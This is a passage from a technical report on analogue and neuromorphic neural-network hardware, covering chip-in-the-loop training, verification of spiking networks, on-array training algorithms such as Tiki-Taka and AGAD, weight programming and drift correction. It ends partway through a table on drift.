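BrainScaleS-2 has 512 analogue neuron circuits, which differ slightly in their thresholds and time constants. In *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) trained networks with the chip in the loop, much as in physics-aware training. The chip runs the network while converters sample the membrane potentials every 1.7 microseconds. A computer puts the measured potentials and spikes into an idealised model of the network, calculates surrogate gradients and writes new weights to the chip.

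The team shrank the images of handwritten digits to 16 × 16 pixels and used one hidden layer of 246 neurons. The chip classified 97.6% of test images correctly, compared with 98.0% for the same network in software. It processed 85,000 images per second at about 200 milliwatts, or 2.4 microjoules per image for the whole chip. The analogue circuits gave no clear energy advantage. In the team's comparison, a digital Intel research chip reached 97.9% at 1.7 microjoules per image, although Intel made that chip with a much newer manufacturing process.

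The team deliberately detuned the neurons to test how much variation training can compensate for. Although the computer's model treated all neurons as identical, accuracy hardly changed until the spread in thresholds and time constants exceeded 30%, which is more than the spread on an uncalibrated chip. With larger spreads, some neurons had a resting potential above their threshold.

On spoken digits, the chip did better than the software version (76.2% against 71.2%). The team suspected that analogue noise had kept the network from memorising its training examples. The gap narrowed when they varied the training examples artificially, with the chip reaching 80.6% and the software 79.9%, which fits that explanation.

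Weis, Spilger and colleagues (2020) report in *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* that the chip's output also varies between trials, so the same image may produce slightly different spikes each time.

### Larger systems and models

Intel's Hala Point, announced in April 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can hold up to 1.15 billion neurons. In August 2025, Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips and more than 2 billion neurons. The neuron counts measure capacity, and neither announcement described a trained network of that size that could compete with leading AI models.

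The largest spiking models are trained on conventional hardware. In September 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, two language models with 7 and 76 billion parameters that it had trained on GPUs. Kashif and colleagues report that IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip inspired by the brain, runs a language model with 3 billion parameters across 16 cards, but the model uses 4-bit numbers instead of spikes.

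Katti and colleagues say that difficult training, immature software and a shortage of suitable applications have held back Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2. They expect neuromorphic chips to become suitable for sensors and robots well before they are suitable for data centres.

### Timing errors, lost spikes and rounding

A spiking network can be sensitive to small changes in timing. In the two-input example, if B's spike arrives one step early, V reaches 1.03 at step 2 and the unit fires two steps sooner. If B's spike is lost, V reaches only 0.907 at step 4 and the unit doesn't fire.

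Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, measured how sensitive a spiking network was to the timing of its input events. The network has 3.3 million parameters and recognises spoken commands. For 100 recordings, Dikmen tested every way of moving a single event by 5 milliseconds, 725,070 changes in all. Moving one event could make the network misclassify 13 of the 84 recordings it had originally classified correctly. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, because other shifts corrected existing mistakes.

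Five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful shifts. A search guided by surrogate gradients had to try 73% of all possible shifts of the correctly classified recordings before it found a harmful one for each of the 13 vulnerable recordings. An engineer who tests a few random shifts or relies on a standard gradient attack could therefore miss a vulnerable input.

Reversing the order of recordings processed together changed 531 of the software's 9,981 answers, because the program mixed data from different recordings. Exact arithmetic does not prevent this kind of change, but keeping the recordings separate at two points in the network removed it.

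Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, can make a network less sensitive to losing neurons later. When Cramer and colleagues silenced 15% of the hidden neurons, the error rate rose by 37% of its original value in a network trained without dropout and by 10% in one trained with it.

Limited weight precision can create or suppress spikes. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, give two examples in which weights of up to 100 become whole numbers of up to 3:

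- A weight of 80 just reaches a threshold of 80. After rounding, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron stays silent.
- Two weights of 50 fall short of a threshold of 120. After rounding, each weight is 2 and the threshold is 4, so the neuron fires.

The paper rounds thresholds up and proves that rounding cannot cause a false spike if the exact input is more than 100·m/(2W) below the threshold, where m is the number of inputs and W is the largest whole-number weight. With ten inputs, this margin is 167 when W is 3 and 3.9 when W is 127, as with 8-bit weights. The margin allows for the worst case, in which all the rounding errors point the same way.

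### What formal verification can handle

Formal verification tries to prove that no allowed change to an input can alter the network's answer. One approach is to write the network as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and use a program called an SMT solver to search for a counterexample. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* demonstrated this in 2023 on a small flower dataset and on handwritten digits.

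*Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) made the verification problem smaller by letting each input spike only once, with brighter pixels spiking earlier. An attacker may shift spikes in time by a total of at most Δ steps. For a network with 10 hidden neurons, 5 time steps and Δ = 1, the solver took about 44 minutes on average to prove that an image was safe. Trying every allowed shift gave the same answers in 0.16 seconds.

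This exhaustive search also worked with 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps, taking about 5 seconds per image for Δ = 1 and 29 minutes for Δ = 2. For an image with 784 pixels, Δ = 2 allows up to about 1.2 million variations. Δ = 3 would allow hundreds of times more, which would take days per image at the same speed. Similarly, an exhaustive search on Dikmen's much larger speech network can establish that 71 correctly classified recordings are safe from any single 5-millisecond shift, but it doesn't cover two shifts at once. Seong and colleagues did not verify convolutional networks, and the small networks they used for the comparison with the solver were only 59% to 79% accurate.

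Another approach calculates an upper and a lower bound for every membrane potential. If both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, the neuron's output is certain. Otherwise it could be 0 or 1, and this uncertainty spreads through later layers and time steps. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, used such bounds to train small image classifiers. In their best case, the error rate under attack fell from 50.7% to 13.0%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. They measured this improvement against one kind of attack. Their bounds cover only a chosen set of uncertain input spikes, and they acknowledge that the method can't guarantee safety against every change of a given size.

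Researchers also verify networks whose neurons fire at random with known probabilities. A model checker works through all possible states and calculates, for example, the probability that a neuron eventually stays silent. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Five neurons with 100 possible potentials each have 10 billion combinations. Zandian Jazi and colleagues reduce the number of states about 17-fold per neuron by rounding the weights, but they study small circuits, not image or speech classifiers. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) proposes formal proofs for medium-sized models and ordinary testing for large ones.

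All these proofs concern a mathematical model with known weights and thresholds. On Loihi 2, the model can match the chip exactly if it includes the chip's rounding and order of operations. For BrainScaleS-2, a proof would also have to cover the range of every threshold, time constant and noise source, which makes many more neurons uncertain.

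## Updating weights directly on an analogue array

In most of the methods described so far, a digital memory holds the weights and the analogue hardware receives a copy. On-chip training has no master copy and changes the conductances in the crossbars directly. This suits equipment that must keep adapting after it leaves the factory. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) gives medical sensing and predictive maintenance as examples, where conditions change and the data may be confidential. Training on the array could also save energy, since the weights never leave the memory. For thousands of chips with the same fixed task, hardware-aware training remains more practical.

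Training demands much more of the devices than inference does. If a chip receives finished weights, write errors enter only once, when the weights are loaded. During on-chip training, each write error changes the next output, and so the next gradient and the next write. Wu and colleagues also point out that engineers can tune a chip's converters to a finished network, but during training the weights and signals keep changing.

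### Pulses and unequal steps

The gradient for one weight is its input times the error at its output. An array can do this multiplication for all its weights at once, using random pulses. The chip sends pulses along each row with a probability proportional to the input, and along each column with a probability proportional to the error. A device changes only when a row pulse and a column pulse reach it together.

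In the small crossbar from the start of this report, the weight of −1.0 had an input of 0.3 and an error of −0.2. Over 50 time slots, the row carries about 15 pulses and the column about 10, and the pulses coincide about three times. If each coincidence raises the weight by 0.01, the weight moves to −0.97, as gradient descent requires.

Each update is right only on average, because a weight can't change by less than one step. If the intended change is 0.002 and the step is 0.01, the device has a one-in-five chance of receiving a pulse. The standard deviation of the result is 0.004, twice the intended change. Halving the intended change to 0.001 reduces the standard deviation only to 0.003, which is three times the intended change. Making smaller updates therefore doesn't remove the noise as it would on a digital computer.

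The range of each weight is also limited, which limits the number of distinct states. A range of −1 to 1 with a step of 0.01 gives about 200. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that successful training usually needs at least 8 bits, or 256 states, whereas RRAM typically offers about 4 bits, or 16 states. Electrochemical memory can have thousands of states but is harder to manufacture.

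The most damaging problem is usually that upward and downward steps differ in size. Take a device whose upward step is 0.01(1 − w) and whose downward step is 0.01(1 + w), where w is the current weight. At w = 0.5, an upward pulse adds 0.005. A downward pulse then subtracts 0.01505, leaving 0.490. The two requested changes cancel, but the weight has fallen by 0.010. More alternating pulses continue the decline:

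| Pulses sent | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.490 |
| 20 | 0.408 |
| 100 | 0.180 |
| 200 | 0.063 |

The weight ends up hovering around zero, where the two steps are equal. This value is called the device's symmetry point. Gokmen and Haensch (2020), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, write the effect of a requested change Δ as

w → w + Δ·F(w) − |Δ|·G(w).

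F is the average of the device's upward and downward responses, and G is half the downward response minus half the upward one. In the example, F is 1 and G is w. If G is zero everywhere, a varying step size only changes the speed of learning. Otherwise, the last term pulls the weight towards the symmetry point, regardless of the training data.

This pull moves the weight away from the best solution. Suppose the best value for the weight is 0.5. At that value, different training examples produce upward and downward pulses about equally often. But on this device the weight can stay at 0.5 only if 75% of the pulses are upward, since 0.75 × 0.005 = 0.25 × 0.015. The weight therefore falls until the network's errors produce enough upward pulses to balance the pull. Gokmen and Haensch compare the effect to a hidden penalty on large weights, with a strength the engineer can't control. In their simulation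 of a network that reads handwritten digits, ordinary training on very asymmetric devices gave a test error of about 15%, compared with 2.0% in exact arithmetic.

### Tiki-Taka

Gokmen and Haensch proposed an algorithm called Tiki-Taka that makes use of the pull. It splits each weight matrix into two arrays, W = γA + C, where γ is a fixed factor. The auxiliary array A collects gradients, and C holds the slowly changing weights. Training repeats five operations:

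1. Run the network forward with the combined weights W.
2. Send the errors backward through W.
3. Apply the gradient pulses to A.
4. After a set number of examples, read one column of A.
5. Change the same column of C in proportion to the values read, and take the next column next time.

If a fraction p of the pulses to the example device are upward, its weight settles near 2p − 1. With p = 0.6, an entry in A therefore settles near 0.2, and the algorithm increases the matching weight in C. With p = 0.5, the entry returns to zero and the matching weight stops changing. Because of the asymmetry, random updates to A cancel out while consistent ones remain. C receives far fewer pulses, so its own asymmetry does little harm. In the simulation, Tiki-Taka reduced the error from about 15% to about 2% with the same devices.

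The algorithm needs devices whose conductance can rise and fall in small steps. Phase-change memory is unsuitable because its conductance rises gradually but falls all the way in a single reset. The original version also needs about 1,000 states, according to Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*. A later version, TTv2, adds up the readings from A in a digital memory and sends a pulse to C only when the total passes a threshold. This averages out noise, and TTv2 can work with tens of states. Stecconi, Bragaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Analog Resistive Switching Devices for Training Deep Neural Networks*, presented an RRAM device designed for these algorithms, with more than 30 states and a symmetry point only 5% from the centre of its range.

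### A symmetry point that moves

Tiki-Taka works only if each device in A represents zero at its symmetry point, which differs between devices. The usual calibration sends alternating pulses to the whole array until the conductances settle, then copies each conductance to a reference device. The chip subtracts the reference conductance whenever it reads A.

A finer step makes this calibration slower. With steps a tenth as large, the device in the table above would need about ten times as many pulses to come equally close to zero. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general form of this relation. On a simulated array of 512 × 512 devices with a step of 0.001, it took more than 2,000 pulses to bring the error in the average symmetry point below 1%. With too few calibration pulses, a small network trained with Tiki-Taka sometimes failed to learn at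 all.

The symmetry point can also move after calibration. Lee and colleagues found that it shifted each time they cycled a device up and down. The conductance stored in the reference device can drift too. A wrong reference adds a constant offset to every reading of A. For example, if the true reading is −0.1 and the offset is +0.3, the chip reads +0.2 and moves the weight in the wrong direction.

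One remedy is chopping, a technique borrowed from amplifier design. The chip periodically reverses the sign of the gradients it sends to A, and reverses the readings to compensate. In the example, the normal phase gives −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2. The reversed phase gives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which becomes −0.4 after correction. The two readings sum to −0.2, twice the true reading, because the offset cancels. But when the offset is large, learning is slow because most of the change in each phase undoes the change from the phase before.

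The algorithm AGAD, which Rasch and colleagues described in 2024, also replaces the fixed reference with one calculated during training. In Lee's version, a digital circuit keeps a running average of A's recent values and uses it as the new zero each time the sign reverses. This removes most of the offset before it reaches the weights, but it needs extra digital memory and arithmetic for every device. Rasch and colleagues' speed estimate covers only the gradient update, so it doesn't indicate how fast a complete chip would train.

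Xiao and colleagues instead estimate the symmetry point during training. Their algorithm, RIDER, uses the combined weights W + γ(P − Q). Gradient pulses update the array P, Q is the current estimate of P's symmetry point, and the difference P − Q updates W. The pulses also pull P towards its symmetry point, so training provides the information that would otherwise require a separate calibration. A second version, E-RIDER, adds chopping and filtering, and in the team's simulations it trained networks to higher accuracy than AGAD did.

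### Several coarse arrays for one weight

Even with a perfect symmetry point, a device with 16 states can't represent a weight very precisely. Li and colleagues combine several arrays on different scales:

W = W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …, with γ below 1.

Suppose the best weight is 0.5 and every array falls short of its target by 0.06. W₀ settles at 0.44. W₁ is scaled by γ = 0.1, so its target is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. W₁ reaches 0.54, which adds 0.054 to the sum. The combined weight is 0.494, and the error has fallen from 0.06 to 0.006. Another array would reduce it to 0.0006.

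The arrays can't all learn at once, because every change in W₀ moves the target of W₁. The algorithm, called residual learning, sends gradient pulses to the array with the smallest scale and keeps the others fixed. After enough steps, that array's values are used to update the array with the next larger scale, and so on up to W₀, which changes least often.

The team tested this in simulation with ResNet-34 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Only the later layers were analogue.

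| Accuracy in % | 4 states | 16 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiki-Taka | 9.8 | 26.7 |
| TTv2 | 11.3 | 65.2 |
| Residual learning, 4 arrays | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| Residual learning, 8 arrays | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Mixed precision | 70.3 | 73.2 |

Using more arrays doesn't always help. On the easier CIFAR-10 with four states, accuracy fell from 92.0% with six arrays to 90.7% with eight. Residual learning also uses several times as many devices for each weight. Its advantage over mixed precision, the most accurate method in the table, is speed. Li and colleagues estimate that its updates take less than a thirtieth of the time.

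### A digital buffer for small changes

Mixed-precision training uses the array for the forward and backward multiplications but calculates the gradient digitally. A digital buffer H collects changes that are too small for a pulse. If q is the nominal step of one pulse and ΔW is the requested change, each update works as follows:

1. Add the request to the buffer: H → H + ΔW.
2. Divide H by q and drop the fraction, which gives the number of pulses n.
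3. Send n pulses to the device, downward if n is negative.
4. Subtract their nominal effect from the buffer: H → H − n·q.

The next table shows four updates of the asymmetric device from the earlier example, starting at a weight of 0.5 with an empty buffer and q = 0.01.

| Request | Buffer before pulses | Pulses | Buffer after | Actual weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.500 |
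| +0.004 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.500 |
| +0.004 | 0.012 | 1 up | 0.002 | 0.505 |
| −0.015 | −0.013 | 1 down | −0.003 | 0.490 |

The requests add up to −0.003, and the buffer still holds exactly that amount, so nothing has been lost to rounding. Requests that cancel before reaching a full step never trigger pulses, so they don't pull the weight towards the symmetry point.

The buffer doesn't correct unequal steps, though. By the pulse count, the weight should be back at 0.500, but it is 0.490. The chip could find this error by reading the device after every write, but that would take extra time and energy. Wu and colleagues leave the error uncorrected and rely on the next forward pass, which uses the actual weight, so the resulting gradient reflects the error. This may be good enough for learning, but an auditor couldn't reconstruct the trained weights even from a complete record of the pulses.

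### What the convergence results assume

Li and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent on a single array has an error floor. Part of the error depends on the device's step size and part on the asymmetry, and in some cases both parts remain however long training continues. For residual learning, they prove that the remaining error shrinks exponentially as the number of arrays grows. Xiao and colleagues prove that RIDER converges at the same rate as standard gradient descent, with an error measure that falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of steps.

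Both teams assume that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is not true of a deep network's loss. They also assume that the gradient's random error has zero mean and limited variance, and that each device responds to pulses according to a fixed function, which in Xiao's analysis never drops to zero. Li's proof also requires the symmetry point to be exactly zero.

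Real devices can violate the proofs' assumptions about how they respond. Renaudineau and colleagues tested 1,268 RRAM devices with a series of pulses meant to lower their conductance. In most devices the conductance fell almost linearly, but in some it showed no clear trend or even rose. The proofs explain why an algorithm should work and what limits its accuracy, but they don't guarantee that a particular chip will learn its task.

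### A Transformer with 123.6 million parameters

Most studies of training on analogue arrays use networks with at most a few million parameters. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues used mixed precision to train much larger networks in simulation. These were Transformers, the type behind most language models.

Their main argument for calculating gradients digitally is that large contributions from different examples often cancel. If one example contributes +10.0 and another −9.9, the sum is only 0.1. An independent error of 1% in each would typically put the sum off by 0.14, more than the sum itself. The team measures cancellation by adding up the sizes of all contributions and dividing by the size of their sum. This ratio is 199 in the example above and would be 1 without cancellation. In a small Transformer, the average ratio was well above 1 for all six types of weight matrix they examined,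 although a few extreme weights can dominate such an average.

An experiment in purely digital training supports the argument. Storing weights or activations (the signals between layers) in an 8-bit format hardly affected the result, but storing gradients that way severely damaged learning. In another simulation, splitting a batch of 128 examples into smaller parts and writing to the array after each part increased the error of the total update, because every write added its own rounding and programming errors.

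The team added three things to the mixed-precision method that Nandakumar and colleagues published in 2020:

- The optimiser AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight using running averages of past gradients.
- A scale factor between weights and conductances. Wide layers need small starting weights, which would otherwise occupy a tiny part of the conductance range.
- Converter ranges that follow the signals. The chip scales each input by its largest value, and repeats a multiplication with a smaller input if the output is clipped.

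The study trained five models with 6.8 to 123.6 million parameters on web text, using about 20 tokens per parameter. The simulated devices were lithium-based electrochemical memories whose behaviour was fitted to measurements. The loss fell in proportion to N^−0.231, where N is the number of parameters, compared with N^−0.238 for digital training. At those rates, doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by 14.8% on the analogue system and 15.2% on the digital one.

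The analogue loss was higher at every size. The following figures for the three smallest models also show how much the additions matter.

| Final loss | 6.8 million | 16.0 million | 29.9 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 method | 10.77 | 10.85 | 10.83 |
| With Adam only | 10.60 | 10.56 | 10.74 |
| Full method | 6.61 | 5.62 | 4.87 |
| Digital training | 6.35 | 5.30 | 4.55 |

Guessing evenly among the 50,257 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.82, so training with the 2020 method achieved practically nothing. Adam alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came after the team aligned the converters. For the 29.9-million-parameter model, the remaining gap of 0.32 means that perplexity was 38% higher than with digital training. The gap also grew from 4% to 7% of the digital loss over these three sizes, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the curve to larger models.

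The team also tested a very small model trained on Shakespeare's text. With eight layers, its loss was 2.29 before they changed the starting weights and the form of the updates. Either change alone reduced the loss to 2.22, and both together reduced it to 1.89. Perfect converters and noiseless reading would have brought it to 1.85, close to the digital result of 1.84, so most of the remaining gap in this model came from reading the array rather than writing to it.

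The choice of memory affected the loss more. With the same method and eight layers, the loss was 1.86 for the lithium-based devices, between 2.04 and 2.27 for different kinds of RRAM, and 2.79 for phase-change memory. The scaling result therefore doesn't apply to analogue memory in general.

The study has other serious limits. Each model was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the fitted exponents would vary between runs. The simulation used 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters, which would take a lot of energy and chip area, but it did not model either or limit the size of an array. AdamW needs two running averages for each weight and the buffer adds a third number, so such a chip would have to hold three digital numbers for every analogue weight. The study makes it plausible that device errors alone don't prevent larger models from learning, but it offers no evidence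 that training them this way would save energy.

### Training on real chips

Physical experiments are far smaller than simulations. The earlier experiments that Wu and colleagues list trained networks with between 9 and about 205,000 analogue weights. The largest model that Wu and colleagues simulated is about 600 times the size of the largest of these networks. Many of the experiments also relied on an external computer to compute gradients or control pulses.

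IBM has concentrated on transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task learns a related one. It described an earlier experiment in *Demonstration of transfer learning using 14 nm technology analog ReRAM array* (2023), then tested TTv2, its chopped version and AGAD on improved RRAM. *Transfer learning on edge using 14nm CMOS compatible ReRAM array* (Ando, Fagbohungbe and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy loss below 1% with AGAD compared with digital training. However, according to Wu's comparison, the network trained on the chip had 16 weights and distinguished two classes of simplified digits. The team ran its image classifier, which had 9.6 million weights, only in simulation. In those simulations, fully analogue models were sensitive to noise introduced when the pretrained weights were transferred to the devices, while partly digital models tolerated noise of up to 20%.

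Lee and colleagues call their September 2026 experiment the first implementation of AGAD on an RRAM array. Their devices averaged only about nine states each. Two arrays of 2 × 2 devices learned to reproduce a target weight of −0.5 along one diagonal, with a mean squared error of 0.005, or a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. This confirms that the algorithm can adjust real, asymmetric devices in the right direction, but learning a few fixed numbers is much easier than training a useful network.

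Renaudineau and colleagues worked with up to 8,064 RRAM devices and updated weights only by lowering conductances. Each weight is the difference between two conductances, so lowering one reduces the weight and lowering the other increases it. The chip sends a single pulse of less than 1 volt, and only if the gradient exceeds a threshold. The size of the gradient has no further effect. Because updates only lower the conductances, the devices eventually have to be reset to a high value.

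The task was to recognise four kinds of bear from 32 numbers that a conventional network had extracted from each photograph. A single layer whose multiplications and weight changes both ran on the chip averaged 69.5% accuracy, compared with 93.3% in software. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.7% across five runs of the same procedure, so the accuracy of one trained chip would be a poor guide to that of the next.

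Networks with two layers did much better:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 90.0% | 1.1 points |
| Forward-forward | 89.5% | 1.4 points |
| Competitive forward | 89.6% | 1.8 points |

Competitive forward learning assigns groups of neurons to the classes and trains them to compete, which takes only one forward pass per example. For all three methods, the array supplied the conductances and received the pulses, but a computer did the multiplications. The results therefore include errors from writing to real devices but not all the errors of analogue computation. The team had to train one layer at a time because random changes in one layer disturbed the learning of the other.

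The trained networks were fairly stable. One trained with backpropagation lost three percentage points after a month, while one trained with competitive forward learning showed no loss over two months. The team attributes the difference to greater redundancy in the second network's final layer.

### Wear from repeated writing

Each pulse slightly changes a device's material, and training sends many pulses. In Gokmen and Haensch's digit-reading simulation, 60,000 images shown 50 times produce 3 million update cycles for the auxiliary array. Many cycles send no pulse to a given device, but one pulse every ten cycles would total 300,000 pulses, three times the write limit of Mythic's flash cells. In the network's first layer, each column of C is due for a change only about 3,800 times, because the algorithm works through 785 columns in turn. The auxiliary array is therefore likely to wear out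 first. Lee and colleagues warn that worn devices change less precisely, which adds errors to the gradients those devices collect.

Mixed-precision training writes to the array less often. Wu and colleagues' largest model took 5,028 updates, although each update could send several pulses to a device. Concern about endurance also led Nandakumar's team to keep the gradient calculation off the array.

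Renaudineau and colleagues used at most about 1,000 pulses per device in a complete training run. They sent 1.5 million low-voltage pulses to each of four devices, which still responded gradually afterwards, and concluded that an array could be retrained more than 1,500 times. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the test returned the devices to high conductance only once every 5,000 pulses, or 300 times in all. The team reset every device before retraining an array for a new task, so 1,500 retrainings would require 1,500 of these harsher resets. Four devices are also too few to show how soon the weakest of several thousand would fail.

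## Writing the weights and correcting for drift

Training in software or with the chip in the loop produces weights that the chip must store as conductances. A single programming pulse rarely sets the right value, so chips repeatedly pulse each device, measure its conductance and correct the error. The stored weights then drift, so the chip needs further corrections for as long as it is in use.

### Write, read back, correct

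The engineer first scales the weights. In the small crossbar used earlier, 10 µS stood for a weight of 1. A column with weights of 0.1 and −0.05 would need only 1.0 and 0.5 µS, which is not much more than the programming noise. Multiplying the whole column by 20 raises these to 20 and 10 µS, and a digital circuit then divides the column's output by 20.

Each device then goes through a loop. For phase-change memory, the IBM study *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* used this one:

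1. Set the device to a high conductance.
2. Read it five times at 0.3 volts and take the average.
3. Stop if the average is within 0.25 µS of the target.
4. Otherwise, send a pulse whose strength depends on the remaining error and go back to step 2, for at most 55 rounds.

The loop succeeded for 99.1% of devices with a non-zero target, which leaves roughly 3,000 failures in a network of 361,722 weights. After 25 seconds, the typical spread among devices that passed was 0.94 µS, almost four times the tolerance, because the readings are noisy and the conductances keep changing after the last pulse.

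Each read or pulse takes about 1 microsecond, so 55 rounds take 0.33 milliseconds. If the chip writes one device at a time, writing this network takes at most two minutes, but writing a billion weights would take almost four days.

Resistive memory can overshoot its target during writing. When it does, the chip in *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) resets the device and starts again. *HARP* instead uses small pulses in both directions, and stops adjusting a device after two consecutive readings within half a level of the target.

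A noisy reading can make the loop accept a wrong value or change a correct one. Carletti and colleagues therefore accept a device only if the average of ten readings is within the target range. *HARP* reads all the devices in a column together. For two devices a and b, the chip measures a + b and a − b. Half the sum of the two measurements gives a, and half their difference gives b. This takes no more measurements than reading a and b separately, but each result averages the noise of both measurements.

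In *HARP*'s simulations with severe read noise, a conventional loop took 28.9 rounds and reduced a small image classifier's accuracy by more than 20%. Reading 32 devices together cut the number of rounds to 9.0 and the accuracy loss to 0.6%. Converters used more than 90% of the energy for writing, so *HARP* also proposes a lower-energy version that only compares each measurement with its target. This version took 18.9 rounds.

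The analogue-to-digital converter can also limit precision. Designers size it for the current of a whole column, so a single device uses only a small part of its range. *High-Precision Close-to-Analog Programming of PCM Cells as Devices for AiMC Edge-AI* (Antolini, Lico and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-nanometre phase-change chip with only 3 bits of resolution for each weight. The team read each device many times and added the results. Read noise pushes some readings to the next converter level, so the total can be used to estimate where between two levels the conductance lies. In theory, M readings add log₂M bits, so 16 readings add 4 bits and 2,400 add about 11.

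The team wrote a digit classifier's weights with an effective precision of 10.5 bits, using 2,400 readings per check. Earlier methods in the team's comparison reached 4 to 6 bits. The extra readings made programming only 6.1% slower, because setting up the circuit for each device takes much longer than reading it.

*Gradient descent based programming of analog in memory computing cores* describes a method that feeds random inputs to an array and adjusts the conductances until the whole matrix product is as accurate as possible. The devices have no individual targets, so their errors can offset one another. The method improved the accuracy of a small image classifier on two phase-change cores by 1.26%.

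### Several devices for one weight

When one device can't store a weight precisely enough, several can store it together. Suppose four devices each have a target conductance of 12 µS and an independent error of 1 µS. Their combined target is 48 µS, with an error of 2 µS. The relative error falls from about 8% to about 4%, so halving the relative error takes four times as many devices.

The devices can also represent different digits of a weight. *HARP* splits a 6-bit weight between two 3-bit devices, so that a weight of 43 becomes 5 × 8 + 3. An error of one level in the first device changes the weight by 8, but if the chip measures the first device before writing the second, it can correct for much of the error. If the first device lands at 4.9, it contributes 39.2, so the target for the second becomes 3.8 instead of 3.

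Large chips already use more than one device per weight. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a network whose 45 million weights occupy more than 140 million phase-change devices. But extra devices don't remove converter errors. In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, a method with four devices per weight tolerated device noise well but failed on two image classifiers when the converters had only 4 bits.

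### Correcting a chip in use

The simplest correction for drift rescales all of an array's outputs by a single factor. Just after writing the weights, the chip applies a fixed voltage and records the total current of some of the array's columns. It later repeats the measurement and divides the new total by the old one. It then divides all the array's outputs by this ratio, which might be 0.56, for example. In the IBM study, this prevented the collapse in accuracy that uncorrected drift had caused. Accuracy still fell slowly because devices drift at different rates, and it fluctuated because of 1/f noise.

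A scaling factor can't restore lost resolution. The converter measures the current before the correction, so once the current has fallen to 0.56 of its original value, a signal that used to span 256 levels spans about 143. Dividing by 0.56 to correct the reading also makes the readout noise about 1.8 times as large.

Some chips correct for drift in the analogue circuit. *Combined HW/SW Drift and Variability Mitigation for PCM-Based Analog In-Memory Computing* (Antolini, Paolino and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype in which each input is a pulse whose length depends on a reference device. As the reference device drifts, the pulses get longer and make up for the weaker currents. If a weight has drift coefficient ν and the reference device has ν_ref, the product still changes by a factor of (t/t₀)^−(ν − ν_ref), so the correction is exact only for weights that drift at the same rate as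 the reference device.

Temperature affects the reference device too, so the same circuit can compensate for part of a temperature change. Alternatively, the engineer can measure scaling factors at several temperatures, and the chip can select one using a thermometer. *A 28-nm FD-SOI CMOS Analog-IMC Core Based on PCM* (Zurla, Vignali et al., 2026) reports errors below 2.14% in matrix-vector products from −40 to +125 °C. That is a good result for the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how accurate a network would be at those temperatures. A shared scaling factor also can't correct for high and low conductances responding differently to heat.

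Batch-normalisation recalibration corrects each column separately. Many image classifiers subtract a stored mean from each column's output and divide the result by a stored standard deviation. To recalibrate, the chip runs a set of ordinary images, measures the new means and standard deviations, and replaces the old ones. The IBM team needed 2,600 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,300 for ImageNet. In its simulation of a year of drift, ImageNet accuracy was 7% higher than with a single factor per array.

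This method doesn't correct errors that vary between weights in the same column, and it assumes that the calibration images resemble those in normal use. If a car recalibrated its network on images from a night drive, the new statistics would reflect the darkness as well as the drift. The method also doesn't suit networks without stored batch statistics, which include most language models. *VeRA+* (2026) instead corrects drift in resistive memory with small digital vectors, and its tests include real devices.

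Recalibration also goes out of date. Karfakis and Gupta simulated a ResNet-50 classifier recalibrated only once, a second after writing. Five days later its accuracy was 7.2% on phase-change memory and 42.7% on resistive memory. With their own method, which spreads out large weights and signals before programming, the image classifiers lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy over the same period.

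Full rewriting repeats the programming loop with a stored digital copy of the weights. It can restore the differences between weights, but it introduces new programming errors, wears the devices and can't repair stuck ones. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* adds that the model is unavailable while the chip rewrites it. Drift also restarts at its fastest rate, and most of a month's loss occurs in the first day.

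Writing weights precisely is of little use without drift correction. In the experiment with 2,400 readings per check, the extra precision gave no significant advantage after a day of uncorrected drift. With correction from a reference device, matrix products were 4.8% more accurate than with single readings, and 9.7% more accurate after two three-hour periods at 120 °C.

### A correct average with a wrong answer

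Suppose a classifier's last layer has three classes, each scored by its own device, initially set to 10 µS. The devices have different drift coefficients. After 30 days, their conductances average 56.5% of the original value, so the chip divides all the scores by 0.565.

| Class | ν | Conductance left | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.03 | 70% | 124% |
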